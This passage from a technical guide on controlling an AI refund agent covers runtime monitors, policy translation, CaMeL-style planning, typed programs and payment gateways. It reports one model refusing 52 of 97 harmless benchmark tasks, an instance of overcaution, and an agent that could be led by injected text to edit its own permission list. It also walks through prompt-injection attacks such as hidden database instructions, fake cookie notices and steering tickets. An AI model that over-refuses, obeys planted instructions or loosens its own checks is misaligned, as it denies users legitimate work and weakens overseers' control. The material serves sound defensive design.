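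Suppose the shop wants every refund to have an entry in its accounts, and the agent makes the payment first. The run breaks the rule until the entry is made. A rule that allows such temporary violations isn't a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt would have to forbid paying first. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the entry arrives and then release both together, much as a database handles a transaction. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce *infinite renewal properties*, again assuming that an algorithm can do the checking. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when it returns to a valid point infinitely often. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties.

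A monitor can hold an action back only if the program can continue without the action's real result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide not to send the email. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key. At the refund desk, look-ups have to return real data and approval requests have to reach a real person, so payments and final replies are the actions a monitor could most easily hold back.

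Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), dealt with events that a monitor can observe but not prevent, such as the ticking of a clock, a component failing or an administrator changing someone's permissions. They compared two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this even though it controls neither failures nor the clock, because it can block the login.
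- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. This is a safety property, because a late delivery is a definite breach. But the breach happens when the clock ticks, and halting the program doesn't stop the clock.

A monitor can enforce a safety property only if every breach comes from an action that the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues showed that an algorithm can test this for rules expressed as finite-state automata, although the test may be very slow for large automata. No algorithm can test it in general for rules that need an unlimited stack of memory.

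The refund desk's monitor can prevent look-ups, payments and emails, but it can only observe new tickets, staff decisions and the passing of time.

### Classifying the five rules

| Rule | Class | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| R1: approval above 200 euros | Safety property | Block the refund unless a matching approval exists |
| R2: identity check first | Safety property | Block disclosures and refunds until the check passes |
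| R3: no data to other people | Information-flow property | Enforce a stricter rule in its place |
| R4: every ticket gets an answer | Liveness property; a safety property once it has a deadline | Report late tickets, or send a reply in time |
| R5: refund terms allow it | Safety property in form | Block what code can recognise as wrong |

R3 is an *information-flow property*, a rule about which data may influence which outputs. Suppose the agent opens Ben's account by mistake while answering Anna. Its email to Anna ends with "Kind regards" if Ben owes money and with "Best wishes" if he doesn't. Either email looks harmless on its own. To detect the leak, a monitor would have to compare this run with the one that would have happened if Ben's account had been different, but it can observe only the run that happened. Code could catch Ben's address copied word for word into Anna's email, but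 not every way his data might influence the email. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the property. For the shop, one such rule would forbid any email to Anna once the agent has opened Ben's account. Labels on data make rules like this practical.

Edit automata can't enforce R4 either, at least when the desk is busy. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a program that opens resources and must eventually close each of them. If it always opens the next resource before closing the last, it may close every one without ever having them all closed at once. Likewise, if new tickets keep arriving before the agent has dealt with the old ones, someone is always waiting for an answer, so the run never returns to a valid point.

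Adding a three-day deadline turns R4 into a safety property, but for the reason Basin and colleagues give, no monitor can enforce it by halting the agent. Schneider observes that such a limit becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds. The shop could allow at most 20 tool calls between reading a ticket and answering it. The monitor would halt the agent before the 21st call, which would satisfy the rule but leave the customer without an answer.

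A monitor that can insert actions does better, because it could send the customer a standard email shortly before the deadline and pass the ticket to a member of staff. The desk would then meet its deadline as long as the mail system works, though customers may not regard a standard email as an answer.

R5 has the right form, since a refund that the terms don't allow breaches it at a definite step. But enforcement also requires an algorithm that can decide whether any finite run complies. No such algorithm exists for "the item arrived in reasonable condition", and the deciding facts may not appear in the run, because nobody at the shop has seen the kettle. Code can check that the order exists, that the return period hasn't expired, that the refund doesn't exceed the price and that the customer hasn't already had one.

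For the rest of R5, the shop could forbid any refund unless there is a record that a person or a second model decided the terms allow it. This rule is an ordinary safety property. It guarantees that the decision was made, but not that it was right.

### Policies that take earlier steps into account

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules like these, which they call policies on paths. Each policy is a function

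π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, P is the list of steps so far, s* is the proposed action with its input, and Σ is information shared across the organisation, such as which agents have opened which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. For R1 and R2 it is always 0 or 1. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who feeds in the same inputs later gets the same verdict.

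Ordinary access control considers only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it misses leaks that combine two permitted steps. Take the rule "no outside email after reading restricted data". In one run, the agent reads the public price list and then emails a supplier. In another, it reads a restricted customer file and then sends the same email. Access control receives the same inputs for both emails, so it must permit both or block both. An administrator could withdraw the permission to send email as soon as the agent opens the restricted file, but then the permissions would depend on what the agent had already done.

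A policy on paths can separate the two runs because P differs between them. It needs only one yes-or-no value from P, "has read restricted data", so it reduces to Schneider's two-state automaton. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that the monitor keep a few summary values for each run, such as the highest sensitivity level the agent has read, whether an approval exists and how many steps the agent has taken.

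Σ matters when several agents share the work. Suppose one agent reads the restricted file and passes a summary to a second agent, which then emails the supplier. The second agent never reads the file itself, so the monitor can catch this only if it records what the first agent read and passes that record on with the summary.

Rules that depend on history are common. *ActPlane* (2026) translated 607 agent policies into rules that an operating system can enforce, and 28% of them needed an "after" or "since" condition. Some popular policy languages don't store history. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon Web Services, and listed Cedar's lack of state as a limitation for rules about the order of actions. A shop that uses such a language needs other code to store the history and supply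 it with each request, for instance as a field that records whether the identity check has passed.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several policies, each a probability between 0 and 1, into one score, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. This is the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, assuming the policies are independent, although several of them may depend on the same fact. If ten policies each return 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the monitor might block an action even though every policy gives it a low probability of violation. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated such numbers against real violations, so the shop has good reason to prefer yes-or-no rules where it can.

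### How rules change meaning in translation

A monitor enforces the formal rule, even if the shop intended something else. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that if the policy permits an unsafe action, the monitor will permit it too. The most common errors in this step probably come from translating rules out of everyday language, and even a short sentence like R1 can be mistranslated in several ways. Suppose a developer writes, "Before any refund above 200 euros, the run must contain an approval request."

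| Run | Developer's rule | What the shop means by R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Request approval for 250 euros; staff approve; pay 250 | Allows | Allow |
| Pay 250 euros; then request approval | Blocks | Block |
| Request approval for 250 euros; staff decline; pay 250 | Allows | Block |
| Staff approve 250 euros for Anna; pay 900 to Ben | Allows | Block |
| Pay 150 euros twice for one order, without approval | Allows | Unclear |

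The developer's rule is a valid safety property, and a monitor would enforce it without error. The last row shows a gap in R1 itself. The shop has to decide whether the limit applies to each payment or to each order, and for a per-order limit the monitor must keep a running total. R1 also leaves open whether "the requester" is the customer or the agent that proposes the refund. If it means only the customer, the agent could approve its own proposal.

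Large organisations have hundreds of rules and would like language models to translate them into a form that can be checked during a run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the whole field. As evidence, it cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations kept the original meaning. It also warns that checking an agent against a wrong specification gives false assurance.

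*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, a generated set of 145,918 pairs of texts and formal descriptions of planning problems, such as stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A model received the text and had to write the description in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Because many different descriptions can express the same problem, the researchers converted the model's description and the reference description into graphs, added every fact that each goal implies and tested whether the two graphs had the same structure.

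The lower figure is for GPT-4o, which received no examples. A PDDL parser could read 96.1% of its descriptions, 94.4% described a solvable problem, and 24.8% described the right problem. About 70% were therefore valid and solvable but described the wrong problem. The upper figure, 34.2%, is for Gemma 2 27B after additional training on the task.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often a model would get the shop's rules wrong today, because the tested models date from 2024 and the texts describe puzzles rather than safety rules. Many of the errors also came from a single mistake, declaring types for objects when the given version of the puzzle had none. The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% still matters, because a check for well-formed output would have passed nearly all the wrong descriptions.

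Newer results on actual rules are much better. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) had an open-weight model translate 714 sentences from the requirements of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. The model filled in a fixed template stating who may, must or must not do what and under which condition, and ordinary code turned the template into a policy. The researchers graded the outputs themselves, but without seeing which system had produced each one. They judged 95.7% faithful to the original sentence when they allowed minor problems, such as a slightly too general name, and 77.0% when they did not.

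Even with an error rate of only 4.3% per sentence, a policy of 50 sentences has about an 11% chance (0.957⁵⁰) of containing no errors, assuming errors are independent.

Some translation errors recur. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most requirements well into temporal logic, a notation that adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. But they often dropped half of a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while the others may only listen. R2 also has two halves, and a translation that forbids refunds before the identity check but omits disclosures looks complete to anyone who doesn't compare it with the original.

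The word "until" is also easy to get wrong. R2 becomes "no disclosure and no refund until the identity check passes", and it needs the weak version of temporal logic's "until". The strong version also requires the check to pass eventually, so a ticket only about opening hours would count as a breach.

Translation systems make more errors in naming actions and objects than in logic. *GinSign* (2025) tested an earlier system, Lang2LTL, in three simulated settings. Lang2LTL got the logical structure right every time, but when each term also had to match the correct action or object in the system, its accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for a warehouse. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports the same weakness in older general-purpose models, which often wrote valid formulas about things that didn't exist in the system. This is the same as Schneider's problem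 with the definition of "send". *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) also found that success rates fall as formulas get longer and their time conditions nest more deeply.

A correctly translated policy can still lose some of its conditions when it is installed. Habib and colleagues loaded their policies into the Policy Machine, an enforcement system from NIST that cannot check conditions such as "after registration closes". As a result, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) applied more widely than the text allowed. To remedy this, they left out conditional permissions, so that the system refuses those actions and another program has to check the condition.

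### Checking a translation before relying on it

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a translation is correct only if the text and the formal policy agree on every decision in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can test this directly because the text is ambiguous, and most existing systems trust a model's output. Each proposed improvement catches some of the errors.

Structural checks are the easiest to automate. They find contradictions, unknown names and rules that can never apply, but they often miss rules that don't match the meaning of the text. When researchers planted 120 errors that gave access to a broader resource than the text allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of an identification number, structural checks found 11.

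Habib and colleagues therefore translate each formal rule back into an English sentence and ask a model, in a separate call, whether the original sentence states that rule. This check and a few simple ones in code flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review, which contained 26 of the 31 errors. If the reviewers correct all 26, five errors remain in 714 sentences, and the chance that a 50-sentence policy has no errors rises from 11% to about 70%.

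Back-translation starts from existing rules, so it is less suited to finding a requirement that nobody translated. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends checking that every relevant requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a requirement that justifies it. Avionics engineers do much the same when they trace code to requirements.

Another approach reduces what people have to read. In *interwhen* (2026), a model first writes a precise specification from the policy text. It then writes the checking code and a proof, in the proof checker Lean, that the code meets the specification. People only need to compare the specification with the policy text and look for conflicting rules. The proof would not catch a mistake in the specification itself.

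Mondl and colleagues use a second model as a critic, alongside Cedar's own tools for checking syntax and contradictions. They translated a policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. The new rules, together with some derived from existing code, would have blocked 253 of 259 recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a record during ordinary tasks. Mondl and colleagues take this high rate as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy, but it could equally mean that the rules are too strict. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to obtain confirmation before any change, and the benchmark's instructions had never required either step. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to read the blocked runs and decide which ones the policy ought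 to have stopped.

For a small set of rules, the shop can use templates instead of free translation. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates, such as "action X requires prior approval by Y", in which a compliance officer only fills in the blanks. Schneider recommends testing a formal rule on concrete scenarios, which is simple with an automaton because one only has to run it. The table of five runs for R1 is such a test. The shop should draw up similar tables before anyone writes the formal rule. The people who handle refunds should fill them in, because they will know whether two payments of 150 euros for one order are normal or a trick.

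## Deciding how much of the control flow to fix in advance

A monitor that enforces R1 or R2 checks whatever step the refund agent chooses next. The shop can also limit which steps may come next by fixing part of the control flow before the run. This restores some of the evidence the shop lost when it gave up its old program, because people can read and test the fixed part. However, it also leaves the agent less free to respond to what it finds.

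How much to fix is a matter of degree.

| Option | When the order of steps becomes fixed | What the shop gets back | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow that the model may only start | Before release | Tests and review of every branch | Staff have to handle cases nobody planned for |
| Plan written before any model reads untrusted data | When the request arrives | Instructions hidden in the data cannot add steps | The agent cannot change course after reading the data |
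| The same plan, with a check before it runs | When the plan passes | Assurance that every branch obeys certain rules | Some harmless plans fail the check |
| Small typed programs that the agent writes for itself | When the agent writes each program | A readable limit on what each program can touch | The order in which the agent calls the programs stays open |
| Free loop | Never | Nothing | All assurance has to come from the tools and the monitor |

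In a fixed workflow, the model reads the ticket and starts a tested program, passing it an order number and an amount. The program follows one of its five paths. Coverage analysis and code review work as they did for the old software, but staff have to handle the half-delivered parcels and gifts that made the shop want an agent.

### Staying inside an approved graph

Attackers can take over a conventional program by sending it more data than fits in the memory it has reserved. The excess may overwrite an address that the program is about to jump to, so that it runs instructions in an order no programmer wrote. *Control-flow integrity* prevents this by keeping execution within a graph of permitted jumps that engineers work out beforehand. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and Erlingsson (2005) enforced it by rewriting existing programs to check their jumps while running. A companion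 paper, *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005), states precisely what the technique guarantees and under which assumptions.

The guarantee restricts the execution path but doesn't protect the data, so an attacker could change a refund in memory from 20 to 2,000 euros without leaving the control-flow graph.

A free agent has no such graph, so something has to produce one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition of control-flow integrity to agents. An agent has it if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. The result of a tool call may select a branch of the plan but cannot add one. The old refund program, with its five paths, gave the shop the same assurance.

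### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built CaMeL, a system that produces such plans, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting.

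1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value in the format the plan asks for, such as an email address. The planning model never receives the value.
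4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and applies a policy before each tool call. Here, it sends the reminder if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise asks the user.

If the email contains the sentence "forward all messages to this address", only the second model reads it, and that model cannot forward anything. An attacker could still trick it into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison had proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023 without step 4, and the DeepMind researchers pointed out this gap.

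### The refund task as a plan

CaMeL relies on a trusted request. At the refund desk, the customer's ticket isn't trusted, so the request comes from the shop and is always the same: handle this ticket under the refund terms. A planning model could respond with the following plan, in which `ask_reader` calls the model that has no tools and the words in capitals stand for fixed emails.

```
ticket  = read_ticket(4711)
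claim   = ask_reader("name, order number, amount, reason", ticket)
account = look_up_account(claim)      # empty unless the details match

if account is empty:
    send_email(ticket.sender, ASK_FOR_PROOF)           # branch 1
elif ask_reader("do the terms allow it?", claim, account) != "yes":
    send_email(account.email, REFUSAL)                 # branch 2
elif claim.amount <= 200:
    issue_refund(account, claim.amount)
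    send_email(account.email, CONFIRMATION)            # branch 3
elif request_approval(account, claim.amount) != "yes":
    send_email(account.email, REFUSAL)                 # branch 4
else:
    issue_refund(account, claim.amount)
    send_email(account.email, CONFIRMATION)            # branch 5
```

These are the five paths of the old program, but a model now extracts the details from the customer's words and applies the refund terms.

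Because the trusted request never changes, the shop has little reason to have a model write a new plan for every ticket. It could review this plan and reuse it as a fixed workflow. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, recommend storing plans known to be safe for frequent requests, mainly to save time and model calls. Writing a new plan each time makes more sense when trusted requests vary, as when staff give an assistant a different task every hour.

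### Checking the plan against temporal rules

CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, when the plan reaches it. If a plan omits a required approval, CaMeL may not stop it until the final step, after many model calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the first tool call:

1. Code converts the plan into a finite set of states, one for each point in the plan, and records which state can follow which.
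2. It labels each state with the tool the plan calls there, the tools it has already called on the way, and whether the arguments come from a trusted source.
3. A *model checker*, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, tests every path against rules in temporal logic.
4. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which revises the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or reaches a limit on revisions.

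In the notation CaMeLoT uses, **AG** means "on every path, at every point" and **AF** means "on every path, eventually". R4 then becomes

**AF**(call_send_email),

and the part of R2 that concerns refunds becomes

**AG**(call_issue_refund ⇒ look_up_account_called).

R4 gains the most from this, since no monitor can enforce it by halting the agent. The checker can examine all five branches and confirm that each ends with an email. This assumes that every tool call returns, but a call that waits for refund approval may not if the approver is on holiday.

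R1 is harder because CaMeLoT leaves out the conditions on branches and treats each branch as one the plan might take. Its analysis therefore doesn't show that branch 3 is only for small refunds. A rule that every refund needs an earlier approval request would reject this plan, although the plan is correct. The shop could avoid this with two payment tools, one of which rejects amounts above 200 euros, and require the approval request only before the other. But CaMeLoT also leaves out the condition that the staff member said yes, so a plan that pays after a refusal would pass the check. The payment service still has to check for a valid approval.

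| Rule | What a check of the plan can show | What has to wait for the run |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Every large refund follows an approval request | Whether someone other than the requester approved this amount |
| R2 | Every refund and disclosure follows a look-up | Whether the look-up found a matching account |
| R3 | The plan opens one account, and all its emails are fixed texts | Whether the look-up returned the right account |
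| R4 | Every branch ends with an email | Whether every tool call returns and the email arrives |
| R5 | Every refund follows a decision about the terms | Whether the decision was right |

For R3, a person would have to read the plan, since CaMeLoT mostly leaves rules about who may read data to CaMeL's checks during the run. The plan also covers only one ticket, so a customer who sends two tickets asking for 150 euros each for the same order triggers two runs that each look fine, unless the payment service keeps a running total.

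Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce 28 of CaMeL's security policies as rules about plans and fully reproduced 22. The other six depend on facts known only at runtime. They also wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as "confirm which computer is affected before isolating it", and for each rule, a plan that breaks it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL's policies cannot express. Their rule for human approval checks only whether the plan requests approval.

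CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. The model chooses from ten fixed forms, such as "b only after a", and code produces the formula. CaMeLoT identified exactly the required actions in 85 of 97 tasks. When four models wrote the formulas directly, the weakest produced a set without malformed formulas or invented names for 12 of the tasks, and the best did so for 96.

### What planning ahead costs in completed tasks

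AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does office, messaging, banking and travel jobs while attackers hide instructions in the data it reads. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate on it as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a later run with an adapted version of CaMeL, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which keeps the loop between model and tools, completed 59.

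In Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and included no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. For another 22 tasks, the plan was permitted but did not do what the user wanted, and 17 plans were harmless but failed both CaMeL's policies and CaMeLoT's rules. A stronger planning model would probably help more with the 22 permitted plans than with the 17 harmless ones that failed the checks.

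AgentDojo's original attacks have become too weak to test security well. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that a selection of them never succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of the tasks with PromptArmor, but only 27.5% with CaMeL.

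Judging by those figures, many businesses would choose the filter. Willison objects that attackers look for whatever gets through, so even a filter that stops 99% of attacks fails. If each attempt independently had a 7.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 30 different tickets would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The same calculation gives 53% at CaMeL's 2.5%, so its measured rate isn't reassuring by itself either. CaMeL also provides a guarantee about which steps can occur, but that is worth the lost tasks only if the attacks the shop fears need extra steps.

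CaMeL is also slower. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the programs CaMeL writes, which are longer than ordinary tool calls. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

### Plans that pass work to other agents

Suppose the shop splits the desk into an agent that reads tickets and one that makes payments, each with its own CaMeL. The first agent summarises a ticket and sends the summary to the second as an instruction. The second agent treats instructions as trusted, so its planning model now reads the customer's words.

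Peters-Gill and colleagues carried out such an attack. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent and the database agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its instruction to a third agent, which handled messages, and that agent wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that it can break control-flow integrity in any hierarchy of two or more agents if some tool returns untrusted data and users can ask the agents to combine their tools freely.

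Multi-CaMeL gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects it if any part depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. Across five models and 949 attacked tasks per model and setting, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

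The same study measured completion rates for harmless tasks with CaMeL's data policies switched off, so those rates show how much fixing the control flow alone reduces task completion.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, without refused tasks | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
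| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

When required to plan ahead, GPT-4.1 failed more than two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise do, while GPT-5.5 failed less than a quarter. Fable 5 was affected least, but its row covers only 45 tasks because it refused the other 52, possibly mistaking the benchmark for an attack. If the trend continues, the loss of flexibility will matter less with newer models. The security benefit may also shrink, since no attack in this benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

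### Programs whose types state their authority

A free agent that has to find all tickets close to their deadline may call the model again for each ticket. It could instead write a small program once and run it. The danger is that such a program might do anything the computer allows.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon that uses types and tokens to restrict what a program can access. The runtime, also called L3M, is built in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A program's type lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages. To use any of them, the program also needs a *token*, a value that it cannot create itself and that carries limits, such as which websites it may contact. L3M creates an agent's tokens when the agent starts, based on permissions that originate with a human.

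Before L3M accepts a program, it makes three checks:

- **Form.** The program has to be a single expression made of permitted parts, with no means of creating a token. L3M checks the syntax first, because merely processing Lean source can run code.
- **Type.** The program may use only the kinds of access it lists. If it fetches a web page without listing network access, it doesn't compile.
- **Permission.** The agent must already hold tokens for everything on the list.

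The program becomes one of the agent's tools the next time the agent starts. A program that lists late tickets would need only read access, and a reviewer could tell this from the program's type without reading the rest of the code.

Some of this rests on proofs and some on trust:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An accepted program names only permitted parts | Proved for the parts it names directly; L3M trusts what those parts do |
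| L3M creates tokens only for access the agent has | Proved |
| Nobody can forge a token | A check during the build enforces this; no proof |
| A malicious program cannot escape these limits | Argued from the design and tested; no proof |

The last claim also depends on Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel and the code through which L3M reaches the operating system. Eisenach and colleagues state that there is no proof that a malicious program is harmless while L3M is loading it.

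A type limits what a program can access, but not how often or in what order. If L3M had a kind of access for payments, a program that listed it could pay the same customer ten times. Rules such as R2 would still need a monitor or a check on the order of steps. But the program's text is fixed, so the shop can test and review it.

Eisenach and colleagues compared L3M with Claude Code on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, using the same model throughout and three attempts per task. Claude Code, with all its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. L3M solved 41.7% when agents could run any shell command and 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. When agents in that last setting couldn't write their own programs, they solved 24.3%, a difference of one task in 37. L3M's prompts didn't encourage agents to write programs, and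 nobody had tuned L3M for the benchmark, so this result is weak evidence of how useful typed programs could become.

### Where a fixed plan goes wrong

The plan can be wrong from the start. In one test by Nikolaou and colleagues, the user told the agent to skip the approval because time was short, and the model wrote a plan without one. CaMeLoT rejected the plan because a rule required approval, but it would accept a mistake that no rule covers. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, although attackers can trick users into pasting harmful text into a request.

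Bad data can also steer a correct plan, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls *branch steering*. The paper's agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and they often have to close a cookie notice first. An attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicks on it because its plan includes closing such notices.

At the refund desk, a customer could write a ticket that makes the reading model answer "yes" to the question about the terms. The plan would then take branch 3 or 5 and pay. The customer could not avoid approval by disguising the amount, because the plan pays the same value that it compares with 200 euros. But a claim of 199 euros for a 40-euro kettle would still be paid unless the payment service compares the refund with the price.

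A plan may also continue with the wrong data without an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for similar machines or dates when they could not find data for the ones requested. The calling agent's plan, written beforehand, had no step to detect the substitution. The refund plan would have the same problem if the look-up tool returned the closest match for a misspelled name.

The interpreter belongs to the trusted computing base, so its bugs matter too. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite research showing that CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined which branch set it.

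Some tasks don't fit a plan fixed in advance. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the latest email says, the steps are in the untrusted text. More often, the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another step, which accounted for most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined under CaMeL. A plan can include branches for such discoveries, but they make it grow quickly. The plans that Foerster and colleagues collected for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Their plans for computer use averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. Even with these branches, the computer-use agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before each step.

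### Choosing a point on the range

The shop can fix each part of the control flow at the earliest moment when someone it trusts knows the steps.

- If people know the steps before release, write a fixed workflow.
- If the steps become clear once a trusted request arrives, have a model write a plan before it reads anything else. Check the plan first if the rules concern the order of steps or how every run must end.
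- If the agent keeps repeating a procedure during its work, have it write a typed program.
- If the steps depend on untrusted data in ways nobody can list, use a free loop, and either withhold the tools that could break a rule or put a monitor in front of them that enforces the rule by itself.

To apply this, the shop could take a few hundred old tickets and ask the staff who handled them what they did. If the five branches cover most of the tickets, the fixed plan should handle those. The remaining tickets need a way to exit the plan, which currently refuses a refund whenever the reading model doesn't output "yes".

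Eisenach and colleagues describe a pattern that would help here. A program gives an untrusted page to a temporary agent with no access to anything, and reduces the agent's reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". The page can then pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to the main agent per call, though the answer can still be wrong. The refund plan could use the same three answers and send "unclear" tickets to a free agent. That agent may look up the verified customer's account and draft a proposal for staff, but has no tool for paying or sending email. If staff keep resolving one kind of unclear ticket in the same way, the shop can add a branch for it and test that branch like the others.

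## Checking every action outside the model

A refund agent in a free loop can call the payment tool whenever the model chooses, so R1 and R2 depend on a reference monitor that blocks the wrong calls. To meet Anderson's requirements for such a monitor, the shop must find every route to what it wants to protect, put a check on each route, keep the policy where the agent cannot change it, and keep the checking code small enough to test completely.

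### Finding every route

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term *action boundary* for every interface through which an agent can reach or affect something protected. These interfaces include files, commands, network connections and anything the agent stores for later. The monitor can consist of several checkpoints, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a filter on outgoing network traffic, as long as together they cover every relevant action and the agent cannot get around them.

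The shop should start with what it wants to protect, because a list of the agent's five tools would miss some of the routes to it.

| What the shop protects | Possible routes | Where to put the check |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Refund tool, staff chat command, maintenance script, vouchers | In the payment service, which all four use |
| Customer data | Look-up tool, an old export file on a shared drive | In the account database; block the agent's access to the drive |
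| Outgoing messages | Email tool, automatic receipts, any web address the agent can open | In the mail gateway and the receipt template; block all other connections |
| Policy and approval records | Any file or database the agent can write to | On a separate system that gives the agent no write access |

A check in the harness would cover the refund tool but not the maintenance script, which never passes through the harness. Blocking all other connections also keeps the agent's computer from using routes that nobody thought of.

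The last row is easy to overlook. The coding agent Amp could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking. Instructions hidden in something the agent read could make it add a command to the list and then run it. Amp's permission check could work correctly and still allow the attack, because the attacker had changed the policy. At the refund desk, the same danger applies to the 200-euro limit, the list of verified accounts and the approvals. If the monitor took approvals from a notes field that the model can fill in, R1 would again depend on the model.

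### One refund request at the gateway

Suppose Anna wants 250 euros back for a damaged coffee machine that cost 320, and the shop applies the 200-euro limit to the total refunded on each order. The model proposes the refund, and the harness passes the call to a gateway in the payment service.

1. The gateway confirms that the call comes from the harness, belongs to an open ticket and has the right form. It rejects a malformed call, such as one with a negative amount, instead of guessing what the model meant.
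2. It checks its own records for a successful match between this ticket and Anna's account, as R2 requires.
3. It confirms that the order belongs to that account.
4. It adds the 250 euros to any earlier refunds for the order and confirms that the total doesn't exceed 320.
5. The total is above 200 euros, so the gateway looks for an approval that names this order and this amount, comes from someone other than the requester, and hasn't paid for an earlier refund.
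6. It pays and marks the approval as used in a single transaction. Otherwise, two calls arriving at the same moment could both use it.

The gateway reads the approval at the moment of payment because staff may have withdrawn it since the agent last asked. If there is no approval, the gateway refuses the payment and returns the reason. The harness adds this reason to the prompt so that the model can request approval.

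The decision depends on eight yes-or-no conditions: one in each of the first four steps, whether the total is at most 200 euros, and three about the approval. That makes 2^8 = 256 combinations, of which nine should lead to payment. A computer can try all 256 in less than a second, so the shop doesn't need a coverage criterion to choose which ones to test. Testers still have to check the code that works out each condition, including the boundary at 200 euros.

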